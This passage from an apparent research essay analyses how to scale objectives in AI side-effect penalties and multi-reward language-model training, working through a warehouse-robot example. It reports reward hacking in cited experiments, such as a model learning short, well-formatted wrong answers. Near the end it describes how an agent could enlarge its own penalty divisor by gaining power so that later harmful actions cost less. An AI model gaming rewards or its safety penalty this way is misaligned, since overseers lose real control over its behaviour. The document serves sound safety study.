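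Ecoffet and Lehman point out that deleting hopeless options before calculating the scale wouldn't work in general, because a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring that option back, however little credence the theory had. In a penalty, the no-op changes nothing, so it beats every other action on every objective, and deleting beaten options would leave only the no-op. If a designer exempted the no-op from the comparison, toppling the stack would be deleted, because pushing a crate blocks the same number of aisles and uses the same amount of energy but breaks no glass. But if toppling used 4 watt-hours instead of 10, less than any other route, it would stay on the list and the shortcut would again have the lowest penalty.

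### Scales that move during learning

A designer who averages over states also has to decide when to record them. If the averages come from the states the agent currently visits, the weights and the policy can keep changing each other, as in an environment Ecoffet and Lehman describe. Two theories there have equal credence. The first assigns 0 to going left and 100 to going right, and the second assigns the reverse. Each path leads to another decision, where both theories favor the same action but by different amounts. On the left, the worse action scores 4 lower than the better one under the first theory and 20 lower under the second.

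At the starting point, both theories have a variance of 2,500. If the agent goes left, the variances at the next decision are 4 and 100, so the averages are 1,252 and 1,300. The first theory's smaller average gives it slightly more weight, so the agent switches to going right. The figures are reversed there, so it switches back. Going each way half the time would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm that might learn to do this, but they haven't tested it.

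A penalty scaled by averages over visited states can get stuck in the same way. Suppose that at a junction, going left blocks one aisle and going right uses 50 watt-hours. After either turn the robot can finish without further side effects, but the worst it could do differs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Most aisles it could block in the next room | 1 | 2 |
| Most energy it could use in the next room (Wh) | 60 | 50 |
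| Average aisle range, including the junction | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average energy range, including the junction (Wh) | 55 | 50 |
| Resulting penalty for going left | 1 | 0.67 |
| Resulting penalty for going right | 0.91 | 1 |

The averages favour going right if the robot has been going left, and vice versa. Tuning λ also becomes harder, because a new λ can send the robot to different states, which changes the objectives' relative weights as well as the size of the whole penalty.

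Researchers who train agents on ordinary rewards have a related problem. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which normalizes several rewards so that none dominates because of its scale, cites a 2016 method that rescales an agent's learning targets during training so that the agent can learn from values of very different sizes. *K-Score* (2026) notes that running averages work less well when the distribution of rewards changes, as it does while the policy is improving, and that the results depend on how quickly old data lose their influence. It proposes using a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity and the uncertainty in each estimate. This may estimate the scale more accurately, but it doesn't stop the scale from changing.

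The alternative is to keep the scale fixed. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to answer medical questions, with rewards that include both all-or-nothing formatting checks and continuous scores for correctness. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have the model answer validation questions and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each reward. Throughout training, they use these values to convert each reward r to (r − μ)/σ, and they clip extreme results, for example those beyond 5 in either direction.

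Training can still be unstable with a frozen scale if the weights keep changing. Xu and colleagues also tried a method that continually reweighted the normalized rewards so that each contributed equally to the total. Formatting was easier to learn than medical reasoning, so its score rose quickly and the method reduced its weight. The model then got worse at formatting, the method raised the weight again, and the cycle repeated. Some scores swung widely throughout training, and a few of the rarer rewards collapsed.

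The designer could have a reference agent explore a fixed set of states, record the average range of each objective, and use those figures from then on. The robot's choices would no longer affect its own scale, so it would settle on one turn at the junction. But the weights would then depend on what was at risk in the recorded states. If the agent could break a crate of glass in only one state out of a hundred, and only one crate there, the average range would be 0.01, and breaking a crate later would add 100 to the penalty. Capping each objective's contribution at 5 would prevent this, but breaking ten crates would then add no more than breaking one.

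## Which objectives come to dominate the sum

An objective can decide most of an agent's choices even when the designer gives every objective the same weight. This can happen when the objective has far more at stake than the others, when its values fall into just two levels, or when the list contains several versions of it. Scaling each objective separately removes the advantage of high stakes or a large unit, but not the advantage of having two levels or several versions. It can also make an objective that hardly varies dominate, because it stretches tiny differences to full size.

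### Enormous stakes

The clearest case is the near-absolutist view about lying, which treats a lie as being as bad as losing 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Even a 0.0001 per cent credence in this view can stop a utilitarian from lying to save billions of lives. Their credence would have to fall below 10⁻⁹¹ before they could lie to save a billion people.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such views "fanatical". They want a rule for handling uncertainty to stay neutral among theories. Someone who is very confident in any one theory should not generally have to do things that are very bad according to it.

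The objection that one cannot be unfair to a theory is strong here, because the two theories agree about the value of a life, so their stakes can be measured on the same scale. Giving them equal influence would override a real difference in stakes, so it needs further justification, such as distrust of tiny probabilities attached to enormous values.

Gustafsson's objection to variance normalization also applies to the simplest way of ignoring the stakes altogether, which is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible.

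An objective with enormous values can make the agent careless about everything else, even though a penalty can only discourage actions. Suppose the warehouse robot's designer adds an objective that gives a million points for each of ten shelf labels that stays straight. The no-op total rises from 920 to about ten million. If every change is divided by that total, one crooked label adds 0.1 to the penalty, while the detour's 100 watt-hours add 0.00001 and a broken crate of glass adds even less.

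Range normalization would limit the labels to the same maximum as the glass. Someone still has to judge how much each objective matters. A designer who thinks one matters a million times as much as another, perhaps because it concerns the off-switch, can normalize first and then give that objective a larger weight.

### All-or-nothing objectives

Range normalization stops a theory from dominating because its numbers are large, but a theory can still dominate because of how its values are distributed. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 per cent credence in a bounded utilitarianism. The utilitarian theory's best outcome is ten billion happy lives, and its worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying.

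Under the absolutist theory, nearly every option is either permissible or forbidden, so the difference between lying and not lying covers the whole range. Under bounded utilitarianism, the same range stretches from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony, and the stakes for Sophie's family are a minute part of it. Under range normalization, Sophie therefore should not lie, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 per cent.

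An invented example shows how much the other rules help. In it, a happy life counts as 1, a life of agony as −1 and saving a life as 1. Half of all options involve a lie. Under utilitarianism, all but one in a million options have a value of about zero, and the exceptions are split equally between the best outcome and the worst.

| Rule | Lives that count as much as one lie | Lives Sophie must save before she may lie |
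|---|---|---|
| Range | 20 billion | 202 million |
| Variance | 20 million | 202,000 |
| Mean difference | 40,000 | 404 |
| Median deviation | 20,000 | 202 |

Equal variance reduces the absolutist theory's advantage a thousandfold, but Sophie is still not allowed to lie to save her family. Variance squares extreme values, so even rare ones inflate bounded utilitarianism's standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks everything else in the theory. The rules based on absolute differences do better in this example. The result also depends on how common lies are. If only one option in a hundred involved a lie, the gap between lying and honesty would be about 10 standard deviations instead of 2, and under variance normalization Sophie would have to save about a million people to justify lying.

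MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude from such cases that range normalization fails to give theories equal say and that the three rules based on spread do better. They don't think the cases can settle which of the three is best. Sophie's case is strong evidence against range normalization, but it also weakens the argument for variance normalization, because that rule leaves much of the problem in place.

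A designer can create the same advantage just by how they write an objective. Suppose again that the robot can topple the whole glass stack. Breaking one crate adds 0.1 to the penalty under range normalization and 0.26 under variance normalization. If the designer instead scores the glass objective as 1 when every crate is intact and 0 otherwise, breaking one crate adds 1 under range normalization and 2.04 under variance normalization. Variance normalization therefore reduces the advantage of the all-or-nothing version only from a factor of ten to a factor of about eight.

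Some designers may want a rule this strict about glass. But once one crate has broken, the objective's value stays at zero whatever the robot does next, so breaking the other nine adds nothing to the penalty.

### Objectives that hardly vary

Suppose the designer adds an objective for keeping the warehouse cool, and the robot's motor can warm the air by at most a hundredth of a degree. Range normalization adds 1 to the penalty for the route that warms the air most, as much as it adds for the 100 watt-hours the detour uses. Variance normalization has the same fault, because it also divides by the objective's spread, however small.

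The designer can leave out an objective that no action affects, but this creates a jump in the objective's contribution. Its largest contribution stays at 1 as the largest temperature change shrinks from a hundredth of a degree to a millionth, then drops to 0 when the change is exactly zero.

Learned values make the problem worse because they contain errors. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, a typical attainable value was about 240. If the agent's estimates were off by up to 0.1 in either direction, an objective that no action affects could appear to have a range of 0.2. After normalization, error alone could add as much as 1 to an action's penalty. Twenty such objectives could add as much as 20 to the penalty of a harmless action. The designer would then have to lower λ to get the agent moving, which would weaken the protection against real side effects.

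Averaging the range over many states helps when an objective is flat in one state but not in others, because the divisor then reflects the states where the objective varies. An objective that is nearly flat everywhere still needs a minimum divisor, such as one degree for temperature. The minimum is in the objective's own units, so the designer must decide what counts as a trivial difference for each objective. That is easier than deciding how many watt-hours a degree is worth, but statistical rules were meant to avoid such judgements about the content of objectives.

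### Copies and opposites

If the robot's designer accidentally lists the energy objective twice, the range-normalized penalty rises from 1 to 2 for the detour, from 1.1 to 1.2 for pushing a crate, and from 1.22 to 1.27 for the shortcut. The robot now pushes the crate and blocks six aisles. With four copies, the penalties are 4, 1.4 and 1.37, so the robot takes the shortcut and breaks the glass. No rule that scales each objective separately can prevent this, because each copy is already properly scaled.

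In moral uncertainty, credences offer some protection against a theory gaining influence just because it has more versions. A person who discovers two versions of Kantianism divides their credence in Kantianism between them, so the total stays the same. An auxiliary objective normally gets a full weight of its own, so adding another version of it gives the same concern more influence. Dividing the sum by the number of objectives doesn't help, because that shrinks every action's penalty by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The designer could instead give each concern, such as energy, one weight to share among all its versions.

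Opposite objectives also behave differently in a penalty. If one theory values charge in the battery and another disvalues it equally, their signed values cancel and the agent can ignore both. A penalty adds the size of each change, so the two count double. Suppose the second objective is the first with its sign reversed. The detour then changes one by −100 and the other by +100, and each change adds 1 after range normalization. The detour's penalty is 2, the same as with two copies of the first objective.

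This relies on each result having a fixed score, as in the warehouse table. If the agent instead learns how well it could empty the battery, the detour might hardly change that value, because a robot with 800 watt-hours left can run its battery flat just as well as one with 900.

### Size and spread in language-model training

Most experiments on which objectives dominate come from training language models on several rewards at once. They are only indirect evidence about side effects, because the model learns to maximize these rewards rather than avoid penalties for departing from a no-op, but the arithmetic of combining rewards and penalties is similar. GRPO normalizes the sum of the rewards, while GDPO normalizes each reward before adding them.

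Under GRPO, the reward with the largest standard deviation dominates. *MO-GRPO* proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the final training signal equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

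The same paper describes a small Llama model trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for readability and another for accuracy. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese at all in some translations. A larger model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36 per cent of the time under GRPO, compared with 69 per cent when the rewards were normalized separately.

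*GDPO* also reports better results with separate normalization. In a test of calling software tools correctly, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. It followed the required format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO, compared with 76.3 per cent with GRPO. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, another small model got 29.4 per cent right with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. Its answers exceeded the length limit 6.5 per cent of the time with GDPO, compared with 10.8 per cent with GRPO.

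Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, report a very different result. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit. Simply adding the rewards gave an average accuracy of 39.0 per cent. GDPO gave 13.4 per cent, below the model's 25.8 per cent before this training, although 97.8 per cent of the GDPO-trained model's answers met the length limit. They argue that a reward with little spread is mostly noise and should get less weight.

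The proposed method multiplies each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation. It reached 42.2 per cent accuracy and almost perfect length compliance. Each reward has already been divided by the same standard deviation, so the two cancel, leaving the weighted sum of the raw differences divided by a common divisor. The method therefore depends on the rewards already having comparable units, which they did, since both ran from 0 to 1.

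Equal variance alone cannot explain GDPO's collapse in that experiment. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version without GDPO's final step, which normalizes the combined signal across the whole batch of prompts. This version still normalized each reward separately, and it reached 38.8 per cent. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models to call tools with GDPO and with Jiang and colleagues' method under the same settings. GDPO was slightly more accurate on a smaller model and slightly less accurate on a larger one. The evidence does not show that either way of treating spread is better in general.

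A reward with a small spread can be more reliable than one with a large spread. In one of *MO-GRPO*'s experiments, the agent chose repeatedly among 50 options, and several rewards measured each option's true value with different amounts of random error. The reward with the largest spread was the least reliable, and GRPO optimized it at the expense of the more precise ones. Dividing each reward by its spread helped in this case.

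Scaling every reward to the same variance may do harm when one reward is almost the same for every answer. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* describes training with a length-based reward that could vary only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among acceptable answers. When all four answers to a prompt were acceptable, the format reward was the same for each and had no effect, but GDPO stretched the small differences in the length reward to the same variance as any other reward. The paper suggests this as one reason why GDPO earned less training reward than an alternative, but does not test it separately.

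A common divisor leaves the rewards' relative weights unchanged, but it determines how strongly the model learns from each prompt. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the one with the largest scale supplies 91.1 per cent of the variance that GRPO divides by. The paper's method keeps the sum of rewards but replaces the divisor with one based on the correlations between them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved an average of 51.5 per cent of programming problems across four tests, compared with 47.3 per cent with GRPO and 48.9 per cent with GDPO. But a reward with too large a scale would still dominate the sum, as it would in a side-effect penalty.

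### Easy rewards and rare rewards

Rewards with the same range can still have very unequal influence if one is much easier to earn. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with equal, fixed weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, neatly formatted wrong answers. The format and length rewards together gained about 0.70, which outweighed the loss of 0.17 in accuracy.

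The individual rewards were sound, but a correct answer with bad formatting and a wrong answer with good formatting received the same total, so training could not favour the correct one. Once almost every answer was wrong, few groups contained a correct one for the model to learn from. In later tests of one model trained this way, average accuracy had fallen from 55.9 per cent before training to 37.5 per cent, while the equally weighted average of its accuracy, format and length scores had risen from 46.0 to 75.4.

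Yuan and colleagues' remedy raises the weight of rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. With it, the same model reached 60.7 per cent accuracy, but its format score, its length score and the unweighted average of all three were lower than with fixed weights. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether accuracy matters more than format and length, a priority the equal weights didn't reflect.

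Reducing the weight on an easy reward may not be enough. In *GDPO*'s mathematics experiments, a small model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both methods, while its accuracy dipped. With a larger model, halving the weight on length had little effect, and only reducing it to a quarter clearly loosened the constraint. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

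Adding more objectives can make this dominance more likely. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on rewards with many terms. They divided every term by the same number, because normalizing each term separately would have erased the relative sizes the designers had chosen. As they added objectives, a standard learning algorithm tended to settle on behaviour that optimized a single term. A humanoid robot, for instance, learned to run but ignored the objectives about how it should run. Their alternative algorithm removes the part of a secondary objective's update that works against the main task, and it helped most on tasks where the objectives conflicted most.

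Under a side-effect penalty, an agent has no easy auxiliary scores to collect, because doing nothing already gives a penalty of zero. But it can still trade one objective against the rest. A robot that breaks a crate by taking the shortcut past the glass keeps nearly all its charge and its access to nearly all the aisles. Its low total penalty can hide the broken crate, just as good formatting hid the wrong answers.

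Rare rewards have the opposite problem. Zheng and colleagues point out that under GDPO a reward affects learning only in groups where some answers earn more of it than others. Each such group contributes the same amount of signal, measured as a sum of squares. A reward's total signal is therefore proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. If an answer earns an all-or-nothing reward with probability p, a group of G answers contains both outcomes with probability

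1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

For groups of four, this share is 87.5 per cent when p is one half but 3.9 per cent when p is 1 per cent. To equalize the totals, Zheng and colleagues divide the highest share by each reward's share and multiply that reward's signal by the square root of the result, up to a cap. In this example, the rare reward would get about 4.7 times as much weight as the other.

With this correction, a small model learned the required tool-calling format in 14 or 15 steps instead of the 19 it needed with GDPO. The correction mainly affected speed, and final accuracy was within about one percentage point of GDPO's. Adding a third reward, for brief reasoning, reduced format compliance from 97.1 to 94.4 per cent with GDPO, but only from 97.6 to 97.4 per cent with the version of the correction that strengthens positive and negative signals equally.

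GDPO's final batch step does not correct the imbalance by itself. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calculates that when the only reward varies in M of B groups, this kind of step multiplies its signal by √(B/M), which doubles the signal if the reward varies in a quarter of the groups. With several rewards, however, the step multiplies them all by the same factor, so those that vary in few groups stay weak relative to the others.

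The same square root appears when a designer averages variances over states. Suppose a robot's actions affect one objective in every state and another in only one state out of a hundred, and the effects have equal spread wherever they occur. If the designer scales the objectives separately in each state, they get equal weight in the state where the actions affect both. Dividing by the square root of the average variance instead gives the rare objective 10 times the weight of the common one, as under Zheng and colleagues' correction, and dividing by the average range gives it 100 times the weight.

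A larger weight on a rare reward compensates for scarce opportunities to learn, but rarity is no reason to care more about a side effect. A crate of glass that the robot can break in only one room is no more valuable than one it could break anywhere.

### Removing correlation

Rewards that rise and fall together behave like partial copies of each other. If two rewards are normalized to a variance of 1, have correlation ρ, and are added with weights a and b, the covariance between the second reward and the sum is b + aρ. With weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.98, this is 1.28, and the second reward is almost perfectly correlated with the sum despite its small weight. In the tool-calling experiments in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, such shared variation accounted for 34 to 57 per cent of the variance of a plain weighted sum, depending on the number of rewards.

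The paper tries to correct this by whitening, a statistical method that makes correlated quantities uncorrelated. Each new component stays as close as possible to one original reward, and the designer's weights then apply to the components. If Σ is the matrix of correlations between the rewards and w is the list of designer's weights, whitening replaces w with Σ^(−1/2)w.

For two rewards, the second weight becomes

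½ [(a + b)/√(1 + ρ) − (a − b)/√(1 − ρ)]

As ρ approaches 1, the subtracted term grows without limit unless a and b are equal. If a is larger than b, the second weight becomes negative once

ρ > 2ab/(a² + b²)

When two rewards are correlated strongly enough, the second reward's weight becomes negative, and the agent earns more by doing worse on that reward. For initial weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens above a correlation of 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01.

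This happened when the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and a second, with a weight of 0.3, if the answer was also in the required format, so the two rewards were almost identical at first. During training, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because the program that checked answers also accepted the last number in an unformatted response. The actual correlation between the rewards soon fell below the threshold, but the method used a running average of past correlations, which took much longer to do so.

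The tool-calling experiments give weak grounds for using whitening. With three or four rewards, the training reward was nearly 4 per cent higher with whitening, but accuracy on new problems did not improve. With four rewards, accuracy was about 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also normalized each reward differently, so whitening may not have caused the gain in training reward.

Whitening also wouldn't fix the robot's duplicated energy objective. With equal weights, neither copy is reversed, but as their correlation approaches 1, their combined weight falls only from 2 to √2. If we ignore correlations with the other objectives, the penalties are 1.41 for the detour, 1.14 for pushing a crate and 1.24 for the shortcut, so the robot still blocks six aisles. Using Σ⁻¹ instead of Σ^(−1/2), an option the paper mentions but doesn't pursue, would make two equal copies count exactly once.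 But it would reverse the lighter of two unequally weighted objectives once ρ exceeded b/a, which is 0.3 for weights of 1 and 0.3.

A negative weight would be especially harmful in a side-effect penalty, because the agent could lower its penalty by causing damage. The designer would also need to measure the correlation between absolute changes, because the penalty counts an objective and its exact opposite as two copies, even though their signed values have a correlation of −1.

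Merging near-duplicates is safer, as the whitening paper advises. If the designer replaces the robot's two energy objectives with one, the detour's penalty returns to 1 and the robot takes the detour. Merging all correlated objectives would go too far, because attainable utility preservation relies on serious side effects changing many objectives at once. When thirty randomly generated objectives all lose value after an action, the shared loss is evidence that the action did something important, and a method that removed all shared variation would remove that evidence.

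## Who can gain by distorting the scale

People supply the objectives' numbers, designers decide which objectives and options to list, and the agent changes what it can attain through its actions. Each may have a reason to prefer a different scale, but the calculations so far have used the numbers as given.

### When people report their own objectives

Suppose the warehouse's floor manager supplies the aisle objective, the maintenance team supplies the energy objective and a glass importer supplies the glass objective. Each reports how every route would affect its objective, and the designer normalizes the reports and adds up the changes. All three know their reports influence the robot, so they may not tell the truth.

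A voting rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that such rules are rare. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. According to the encyclopedia article *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, every rule of this kind has at least one of three properties: one voter can choose the winner alone, only two outcomes are possible, or a voter can sometimes do better by voting dishonestly. Gibbard also proved a more general theorem that covers ballots on which voters grade the options, so asking for numbers instead of rankings doesn't solve the problem.

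Adding chance helps only a little. Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) that every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over simple rules, each of which lets only one person affect the outcome or only two fixed options win. If the outcome must also be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option would be better for someone and worse for nobody, the lottery only chooses which person dictates the outcome.

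Gibbard's result concerns rankings, but Aanund Hylland extended it to reported utilities in an unpublished 1980 paper. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a new proof, which assumes that people can't discern differences in utility below some fixed size. A strategy-proof rule that satisfies a weak form of unanimity must draw one person at random and do what that person wants. For the robot, this would mean letting the maintenance team, whose favourite route goes past the glass, choose the route for one delivery in three.

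*Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any normalization with Pareto-optimal results can reward lying unless it amounts to a dictatorship. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) requires only that people whose utility functions belong to a set chosen in advance cannot gain by lying.

These theorems don't matter if one designer writes all the objectives or a computer generates them at random, because then nobody has a reason to lie. Voting theorists often favour methods that elect whichever candidate beats every other one head to head, partly because such methods leave few openings for strategic voting. MacAskill and colleagues likewise give this advantage no weight under moral uncertainty, since the person deciding already knows what each moral theory implies.

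The theorems do matter when an AI learns its values from people who disagree. The Moral Machine project asked the public how self-driving cars should act in trolley problems, and a proposal based on it fits a linear function to each person's answers and averages the functions. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton study what happens under this proposal when a majority and a minority can answer strategically.

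Suppose each person's function is a vector of length at most 1, and the minority makes up a share α of the population. The minority can move the average by at most α, while the majority can move it by up to 1 − α, which is more. The majority can therefore cancel the minority's influence and still pull the average in its own direction. This can't happen in a side-effect penalty, because absolute changes never cancel. A supplier can add to the penalty for an action but can't offset what other suppliers' functions add.

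### How range voting becomes approval voting

Range normalization resembles range voting, in which everyone scores every option on the same fixed scale and the highest total wins. An honest floor manager would report that 10 aisles stay open after the no-op or the detour, 4 after pushing a crate and 9 after the shortcut. If the manager falsely reports 4 for the shortcut, the aisle objective's contribution to the shortcut's penalty rises from 0.17 to 1. Its contributions to the other actions' penalties don't change, because the range is still 6.

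In a large group, this reasoning leads to extreme reports. One person's scores then matter only when two options are almost tied. Suppose option a has a true value of uₐ to that person, and wₐᵦ measures how likely options a and b are to be almost tied. Raising option a's score by a small amount brings an expected gain proportional to

Σᵦ wₐᵦ(uₐ − uᵦ)

This sum doesn't depend on the score that option a already has, so the person should raise the score to the maximum if the sum is positive and lower it to the minimum if the sum is negative. Range voting thus becomes approval voting, in which people approve or disapprove of each option. The person should approve an option if it is better than the average of its likely rivals, with the most likely rivals counting most.

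The floor manager's best lie therefore depends on the main alternatives to the shortcut. The manager should give the shortcut the lowest score if those alternatives are the detour and standing still, which keep all ten aisles open, but the highest score if the main alternative is pushing a crate.

The lie can backfire if the manager guesses wrong. Suppose the detour is closed and the designer takes the ranges from the remaining three options. An honest report gives penalties of 2 for pushing a crate and 1.67 for the shortcut. The lie raises the shortcut's penalty to 2.5. If delivering the parcel earns 1 and λ is 0.55, the lie makes the robot stay where it is instead of taking the shortcut, as the manager hoped. If λ is 0.4, the lie makes the robot push the crate instead, which blocks six aisles rather than one.

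With only a few suppliers, an honest report can also be better than any extreme one. Suppose someone values options A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0 but doesn't know whether the other people's scores for them total 1.2, 1.3 and 1.1 or 0.3, 1.3 and 1.5. Honest scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 make A win in the first case and B in the second. Approving only A would let C win in the second case, and approving both A and B would make B win in both.

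Checking reports for accuracy wouldn't remove the incentive either. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, points out that people who can't misreport their preferences still have a reason to adopt extreme ones. This is easier for a supplier, who can rewrite the objective as all-or-nothing.

### What a lie costs under variance normalization

Under variance normalization, the floor manager's lie raises the aisle objective's contribution to the shortcut's penalty from 0.40 to 2.0, but lowers its contribution to the penalty for pushing a crate from 2.41 to 2.0. The crate contribution falls because the designer divides every change in the aisle objective by the standard deviation, which the false report increases from 2.49 to 3.

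Demski describes variance normalization as strategy-proof if all participants assign the same probabilities to the outcomes. The result goes back to Owen Cotton-Barratt's paper *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). *Intertheoretic utility comparison* instead says that the rule resists lying in certain circumstances if the person reporting one utility function doesn't know what the others will be.

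A calculation shows how the two conditions fit together. A variance is defined only relative to some probabilities for the options. Write pₐ for option a's probability, and suppose the chance that options a and b are almost tied is proportional to pₐpᵦ. If someone's true values are u and their normalized report is v, their expected gain from reporting is then proportional to

Σ pₐpᵦ(uₐ − uᵦ)(vₐ − vᵦ)

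where the sum runs over all pairs of options. This sum equals the covariance between u and v. Every report has the same variance after normalization, so the covariance is largest when the report is perfectly correlated with the truth, which means reporting honestly. The argument requires the person's beliefs about close contests to match the probabilities in the variance, and it requires one report to have only a small effect.

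The result doesn't carry over to a side-effect penalty. If each of the robot's three routes is equally likely to be just ahead of standing still before the floor manager's report counts, the average number of aisles that a report saves is proportional to a sum over the routes. Each route contributes the number of aisles it would really block, multiplied by the aisle objective's contribution to that route's penalty. Only comparisons within a column of the table are meaningful.

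| Open aisles reported for the detour, the pushed crate and the shortcut | Divided by range | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by root-mean-square change from the no-op |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 9 (true) | 6.2 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| 10, 4, 4 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 7.0 | 16.2 | 8.1 |

Under variance normalization, it backfires to exaggerate only the shortcut's effect, but it helps to claim that every route blocks six aisles. If all three routes look equally bad, the standard deviation is small because it measures distance from the average, while the penalty is large because it measures distance from the no-op. The divisor in the last column, the square root of the average squared change from the no-op, removes this advantage and makes the honest report the best one, by the same reasoning as for the covariance. This conclusion is an inference from the voting argument, and it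 covers only choices between acting and standing still.

Jameson Quinn, an expert on voting methods, has objected strongly to variance normalization, and Demski reports two of the objections. One is that people don't share beliefs about how a vote will go, and that strategic voting is especially damaging when a rule limits the squares of people's scores. The other is that a voting method should be judged by how good its results are, and strategy-proofness is only one factor in that.

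Misreporting can backfire badly in the warehouse. Suppose the floor manager is sure the robot will never push a crate, and so reports that only the shortcut blocks any aisles. The aisle objective's contribution to the shortcut's penalty rises from 0.40 to 2.31, nearly six times as much. But pushing a crate is now penalized only for using 10 watt-hours of energy, so its penalty falls from 2.65 to 0.24, the lowest of the three options. The robot pushes the crate and blocks six aisles. Under range normalization, the manager could oppose the shortcut as strongly as possible without reducing the opposition to pushing a crate.

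Demski concludes that range normalization is probably better in practice, because strategic voters turn it into approval voting, which works fairly well. Quinn recommended another voting method, but Demski notes that it comes with no theory of how to combine utility functions.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* discusses a related worry, that people with different beliefs will disagree about the variance. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that anyone who adds up people's preferences has to fix one set of probabilities anyway, because otherwise the group's preferences can't both be coherent and respect unanimous preferences. Fixing the probabilities settles which variance to use, but a supplier whose beliefs differ from the official probabilities still has a reason to lie.

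Suppliers can also work together. Quinn expects strategic voting mainly where people belong to factions, and factions can coordinate. In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, the economist Robin Hanson worries that collusion becomes a bigger problem when a vote of size v costs v². The same worry may apply to variance normalization, which also limits a sum of squares. Suppose only the detour harms one supplier's objective and only the shortcut harms another's. With the robot's four options, each honest report adds 2.31 to one route's penalty. If both suppliers instead report equal harm from both routes, each report adds 2 to both penalties, so each route's total rises from 2.31 to 4. Under range normalization, the same deal raises each total from 1 to 2, which is proportionally a larger gain.

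A supplier can also distort Armstrong's random-dictator scale if each supplier names the option it would choose as dictator. It can name an option that is slightly worse for itself than its true favourite but much worse for everyone else. This widens the gap between the lottery and the others' favourite options, which lowers the others' weights.

### Designers who choose the list

A designer can distort the scale without misreporting anything by choosing what goes on the list. Suppose a designer whose bonus depends on fast deliveries wants the robot to go past the glass. Under range normalization, the designer only has to add the option of toppling the glass stack, which cuts the weight of each crate to a tenth. The designer can truthfully say that the robot is able to topple the stack and will never do so.

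Listing an option more than once can also distort the scale under variance normalization. When the list contains each option once, the robot's penalties are 2.42 for the detour and 2.83 for the shortcut. If the shortcut appears twice, perhaps as "pass the stack on the left" and "pass the stack closely on the left", both penalties round to 2.62, but the shortcut's is slightly lower. If it appears three times, the detour's penalty is 2.82 and the shortcut's is 2.63. Broken glass looks more ordinary when more of the listed options cause it. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warned about this kind of adversarial enumeration.

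Designers can also distort the scale by listing several versions of one concern as separate objectives, which gives that concern several times its weight. Each addition can look like thoroughness, so a reviewer who checks the objectives one by one may find nothing wrong.

A company can make such distortions harder by having different people choose the options and the objectives, and by fixing the list of options before anyone calculates a penalty. It can also give each supplier a fixed total weight to divide among its objectives. Dividing each objective by an agreed reference gap, such as the difference between a full battery and a flat one, stops the list of options from affecting the scale. People can still argue over the choice of reference, but they can at least do so in terms of batteries and glass.

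### An agent that can change its own divisor

The agent can affect the scale through its actions. In attainable utility preservation, the divisor SCALE depends on the agent's attainable values. The scaled penalty shrinks as SCALE grows, so an agent that plans ahead has a reason to move to states where SCALE is large. If SCALE is the no-op total, these are states where the agent could achieve more of its auxiliary objectives, which is the kind of gain in power the penalty was supposed to discourage.

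The agent does pay a penalty for the gain, but only once, while the larger divisor makes every later action cheaper. Suppose it raises its no-op total from S to S + Δ. The scaled penalty for this is Δ/S. A later action with a raw penalty of p then costs less by

p/S − p/(S + Δ) = pΔ/(S(S + Δ))

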